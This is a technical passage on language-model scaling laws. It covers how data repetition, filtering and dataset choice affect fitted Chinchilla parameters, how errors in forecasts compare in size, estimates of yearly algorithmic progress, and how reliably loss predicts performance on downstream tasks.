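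After about four passes, another pass over the best pool helped less than a first pass over the worst one, although the best pool's early lead lasted somewhat longer. For ImageNet accuracy, the predicted best choice was to keep only the top 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million samples, or about eight passes over that pool, the top 20% for runs of 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. In a separate comparison, a popular filter that keeps about 10% of the data raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points at 128 million samples, but did worse than no filter beyond 450 million.

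The switching points may not apply to text, since language models differ from the models studied and use a different measure of error. Goyal and colleagues also don't know whether b and τ would stay the same for a collection 100 times as large. The general argument carries over to text more easily: a filter chosen in short runs without repetition may be too strict for a long run.

They also show why a single effective count fails for a mixture of pools. Suppose each pool has a fixed exponent and only its effective number of samples declines with repetition. The mixture's exponent is then an average weighted by how much value each pool has left. As one pool loses value faster than another, the weights change, and so does the average. A mixture therefore can't have the constant exponent that the effective-count formula assumes, unless all its pools have the same exponent or lose value at the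 same rate.

### When the change is not in the finite-data term

A lower E is the clearest example of a change that an effective token count can't represent. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law separately to single-epoch runs on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu that used the same training recipe.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.838 | 217 | 0.300 | 4,964 | 0.427 |
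| FineWeb-Edu | 1.686 | 601 | 0.362 | 8,776 | 0.459 |

Suppose a team keeps the FineWeb law and tries to account for the educational pages by counting each token as m ordinary tokens. For a model with 250 million parameters, the fitted losses require these values of m:

| Training tokens | FineWeb loss | FineWeb-Edu loss | Required m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.54 | 3.21 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 3.20 | 2.88 | 4.2 |
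| 6 billion | 2.82 | 2.52 | about 670 |

Above roughly 7 billion tokens, no value of m is large enough to close the gap between the two losses, because the gap is larger than the entire finite-data term. A team that measured m at 1 billion tokens and used it at 6 billion would forecast a loss about 0.16 nats too high. Assuming a constant gap would be much more accurate, since the gap only falls from 0.33 to 0.31 nats over the whole range. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found a nearly constant gap between these two collections.

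Much of this gap probably exists because educational pages are easier to predict. But the shifts in all five fitted parameters across Ardalani and colleagues' filtered datasets suggest that an effective token count can fail even when the evaluation text stays the same.

Repetition had almost the same effect on both collections. The one-number penalty P was 0.0231 on FineWeb and 0.0218 on FineWeb-Edu. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 3.0 had a much larger effect, reducing P by a factor of 29. A team that refits the loss law's five parameters for a filtered subset may therefore be able to keep its old estimate of P, provided it also keeps its training recipe.

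## How much error does reuse add to a forecast?

One way to judge a forecast error is to compare it with the effect of extra compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted values, doubling Chinchilla's compute and dividing it optimally between parameters and tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.018 nats. An error of 0.05 nats is therefore equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of five to nine, depending on whether the forecast is too high or too low.

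Forecasters use the law to project the loss of future training runs, to estimate how much running short of text or losing a source would raise the loss, and to separate gains due to scale from gains due to better methods. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI used the faulty 2022 values to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. A popular blog post used them to argue that developers might run out of text. The finite-data term makes up 63% of Chinchilla's reducible loss with those values but 48% with the corrected ones, so the case for a shortage was weaker than it looked.

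### What does losing half the text cost?

The random-subset formula predicts that training Chinchilla on only a random half of its 1.4 trillion tokens would raise its loss by 0.031 nats under the unrounded 2022 values and 0.022 nats under the corrected ones.

There are two useful ways to convert this into compute. One is to ask how far an optimally divided budget could shrink before the loss rose by as much. The reducible loss of such a budget is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so the answer is

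(R_half/R_all)^((α+β)/αβ)

where R_half and R_all are the reducible losses with half and all of the text. The other is to ask how much compute the team would need to recover the original loss by training a larger model on the remaining half.

The table also includes cases where β is 0.03 or 0.07 lower on the new data. 0.03 is about the difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and 0.07 is the spread across most of Ardalani and colleagues' filtered datasets. "B adjusted" means that B also changes, to keep the finite-data term at 100 billion tokens the same.

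| Values used | Predicted loss with all the text | Cost of halving (nats) | Equivalent cut in an optimal budget | Compute needed to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit, unrounded | 1.921 | 0.031 | 2.3-fold | 1.9 times the original |
| Refit | 1.974 | 0.022 | 2.1-fold | 1.2 times |
| Refit, β lower by 0.03, B adjusted | 1.980 | 0.021 | 2.1-fold | 1.2 times |
| Refit, β lower by 0.07, B adjusted | 1.989 | 0.021 | 2.0-fold | 1.2 times |
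| Refit, β lower by 0.03, B kept | 2.073 | 0.046 | 2.6-fold | 5.3 times |

The two fits give nearly the same equivalent cut, because the 2022 values also overstate how much compute lowers the loss. But their estimates for recovery are far apart. A team using the 2022 values would plan for 90% more compute, rather than the 22% more that the corrected values imply.

B and β are only safe to reuse as a pair. A change in β does little harm if B changes with it. A lower β makes the finite-data term larger at 1.4 trillion tokens, but each halving of the text then raises the term by a smaller percentage, and the two effects almost cancel. Lowering β alone is far worse, because it more than doubles the finite-data term. With β lower by 0.07 and B unchanged, no model would be large enough to recover the loss.

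The formula poorly predicts the effect of removing a particular source. Code made up 4% of Chinchilla's training tokens, and removing a random 4% would raise the loss by about 0.001 nats. But the choice of sources can matter far more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the total amount fixed, cut its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by 0.39 nats.

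### Separating scale from better methods

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress in language models came from scale. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published losses on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 (both from Wikipedia) or Penn Treebank, an older benchmark. They then let the two reducible terms of the Chinchilla formula shrink with the year of publication, Y:

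L = (A/N^α)·e^(−r_N(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−r_D(Y−Y₀))

Here r_N and r_D are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the parameter and data terms of the loss when N and D stay fixed. A year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(r_N/α) and the data by e^(r_D/β). The product of these two factors is the gain in effective compute.

A and B differ between test texts. All models share the same exponents and rates of progress, and the only property of the training text in the formula is its size. E is set to zero because the data could not determine it.

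Ho and colleagues chose this formula by cross-validation, predicting each model's loss from a fit to all the others. In the March 2024 version of their paper, the mean squared error was 0.0486 for the chosen formula, 0.0510 when the exponents and rates also differed between test texts, and 0.0523 when the test texts shared all parameters. This supports sharing exponents between test texts. It is weak evidence about training texts, because only three benchmarks were used and two of them share the same test articles. The errors are also large, at about 0.22 nats for a typical model.

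The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the shared exponent. In the final version, β is 0.030 and r_D is 0.038, so a year of progress multiplies the effective data by about 3.5. With the same r_D, the multiplier would be 6.7 if β were 0.020 and 2.1 if β were 0.050, the two ends of its 90% interval. Nearly all the measured progress is in the data term, and Ho and colleagues almost always estimate zero gain from using parameters better.

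That makes training text a serious problem for the method. If developers choose better text each year, the improvement appears in the fit as algorithmic progress, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which is a drop in loss of 0.105 nats. The change of sources in the Wikipedia experiment had an effect equal to nearly four years of progress at that rate.

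Ho and colleagues checked one difference in training text. About 85% of their models had trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set. When they fitted only those models, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 5.7 months by their estimate, compared with 6.1 months in the main fit. Changing how they counted repeated text in D made more difference.

| What D counts | Halving time (months) | 95% interval | Gain per year |
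|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset (main fit) | 6.1 | 2.6 to 14.8 | 3.9× |
| All tokens seen, models with known epochs | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 | 16× |
| All tokens seen, unknown epochs set to one | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 | No significant gain |
| Repeats discounted, models with known epochs | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 | 12× |
| Repeats discounted, unknown epochs set to one | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 | 4.2× |

When Ho and colleagues added an irreducible loss term, E, the halving time only changed to 5.4 months. They take this as a sign that leaving E out is harmless. But the fitted value of E was zero for WikiText-103, so the check mostly shows that their data can't determine E.

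Combining different versions of the formula gives a doubling time of 7.5 months, or a gain of about 3× per year. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though no pair of models in the data used for the estimate shows a gain that large.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods directly by removing them from small models. Together, the changes it tested improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. Most of the historical gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, and the gain from that switch grew with scale. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 subtracted, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

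Different exponents would produce this pattern. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−s₀) with the old method and C^(−s₁) with the new one. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, the new method reduces that compute by a factor proportional to C^(1−s₀/s₁), which is constant only if the exponents are equal. Researchers who use a model like Ho and colleagues' main one, which gives every design the same exponents, can therefore mistake the effect of growing compute for a series of new inventions.

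Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1× per year since 2012, when they extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long. They ran no experiments on training data, and suggest that better data could explain some of the gap between their total and the one Ho and colleagues found.

These estimates also use the Chinchilla law directly. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues calculated that following DeepMind's advice instead of Kaplan and colleagues' reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on scale. Their final version lowered this to between 1.25 and 1.6, possibly because the correction to the 2022 values came out between the two versions. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain at a factor of 3.7.

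Other estimates measure capability or price instead of loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices, and gets about 3× per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and gets 4× or 5×, depending on which Llama family it uses to measure the effect of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tracks the least compute any model needed to reach each capability level.

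Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and gives a best guess of 10× per year, including gains from post-training. It repeats Parker Whitfill's criticism, which applies to Ho and colleagues' approach, that treating progress as a function of time alone assumes every laboratory has equally good methods and data at any moment. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

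| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | |
| Ho and colleagues, all versions of the formula | 3× | 1.4× to 130× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4× to 5× | 1× to 10× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | 60× | |

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has contributed far more than most of the recent improvements in method. Epoch AI finds this plausible but not settled, because some studies still find fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output. If the argument is right, the loss law's parameters have been changing with the data. When a forecast keeps them fixed and adds a separate trend for "algorithms", part of that trend is then error from reusing the parameters.

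### Why distant forecasts depend on E

Soon after the Chinchilla paper appeared, readers noticed that its law and the earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues predict similar losses over a wide range of compute and then diverge. The earlier law for compute, roughly L = 26.4/C^0.05, has no floor, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as compute grows. The table compares it with the refitted Chinchilla law when compute is divided optimally between model size and training data. The two laws were fitted using different text and tokenizers, so only their trends are comparable.

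| Compute (FLOP) | Law without a floor | Refitted Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.18 | 1.86 |

Most of Ho and colleagues' models lie between about 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the two laws are hard to tell apart. They think this is why their exponents are so much lower than DeepMind's.

Within the range of the training runs used for the fit, errors in the other fitted parameters can offset an error in E. This offset shrinks along with the reducible terms as N and D grow, so the error in the forecast approaches the full error in E. For example, the gap between the losses predicted by the unrounded 2022 fit and the refit grows from 0.053 nats for Chinchilla to 0.124 nats as N and D go to infinity.

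The effect on compute is much larger. According to the refit, reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 6,400 times Chinchilla's compute. If E were one standard error (0.03) lower, and A and B rose to keep Chinchilla's predicted loss the same, it would take about 450 times Chinchilla's compute.

### Which errors are largest?

The next table ranks the errors for a forecast at Chinchilla's size and training length.

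| Source of error | Approximate size (nats) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| E differs between datasets | 0.15 to 1.1 | FineWeb-Edu compared with FineWeb, and with code |
| The tokenizer or the mix of sources changes | 0.2 to 0.4 | 10% more tokens for the same text; the Wikipedia experiment |
| β changes but B does not | 0.10 | β lower by 0.03 |
| The original fit was faulty | 0.05 | 2022 fit compared with the refit |
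| The formula omits the interaction of N and D | 0.02 to 0.07 | Videau and colleagues' average errors |
| β has only two decimals | 0.02 | 0.28 instead of 0.2849 |
| β differs but the finite-data term is right at 100 billion tokens | 0.01 to 0.02 | β lower by 0.03 or 0.07 |

Which parameters matter most depends on what is being forecast. The exponents matter most for forecasting how much the loss will fall between two runs on the same new dataset, because E cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

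### From loss to ability

To predict a model's score on a task from its forecast loss, researchers usually fit a curve relating validation loss to task score on small models, then read off the score at the forecast loss. Some studies have found that models with the same pretraining loss do about equally well on tasks, whatever their size and training length, which would make this step fairly safe.

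*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

They also compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection, and changed only the text used to measure validation loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, training on RedPajama looked better when the validation text was C4, but the order reversed when it was code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two followed the same curve with C4 as the validation text, but training on C4 looked much better with the code.

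The reversal probably occurs because C4 contains little code. A model trained on it must be large or well trained to reach a given loss on code, and such a model will also be good at English tasks. Changing the validation text changes the models' losses but not their task scores, so a comparison of the two collections at equal compute would come out the same with either text. However, a curve relating loss to ability that was fitted on one training dataset may not hold for another.

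The 39% also depends on which models are tested. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, and a clearer trend in another with a wider range. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one collection and improved smoothly in the other. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say better measurement and fitting could make such forecasts more reliable.
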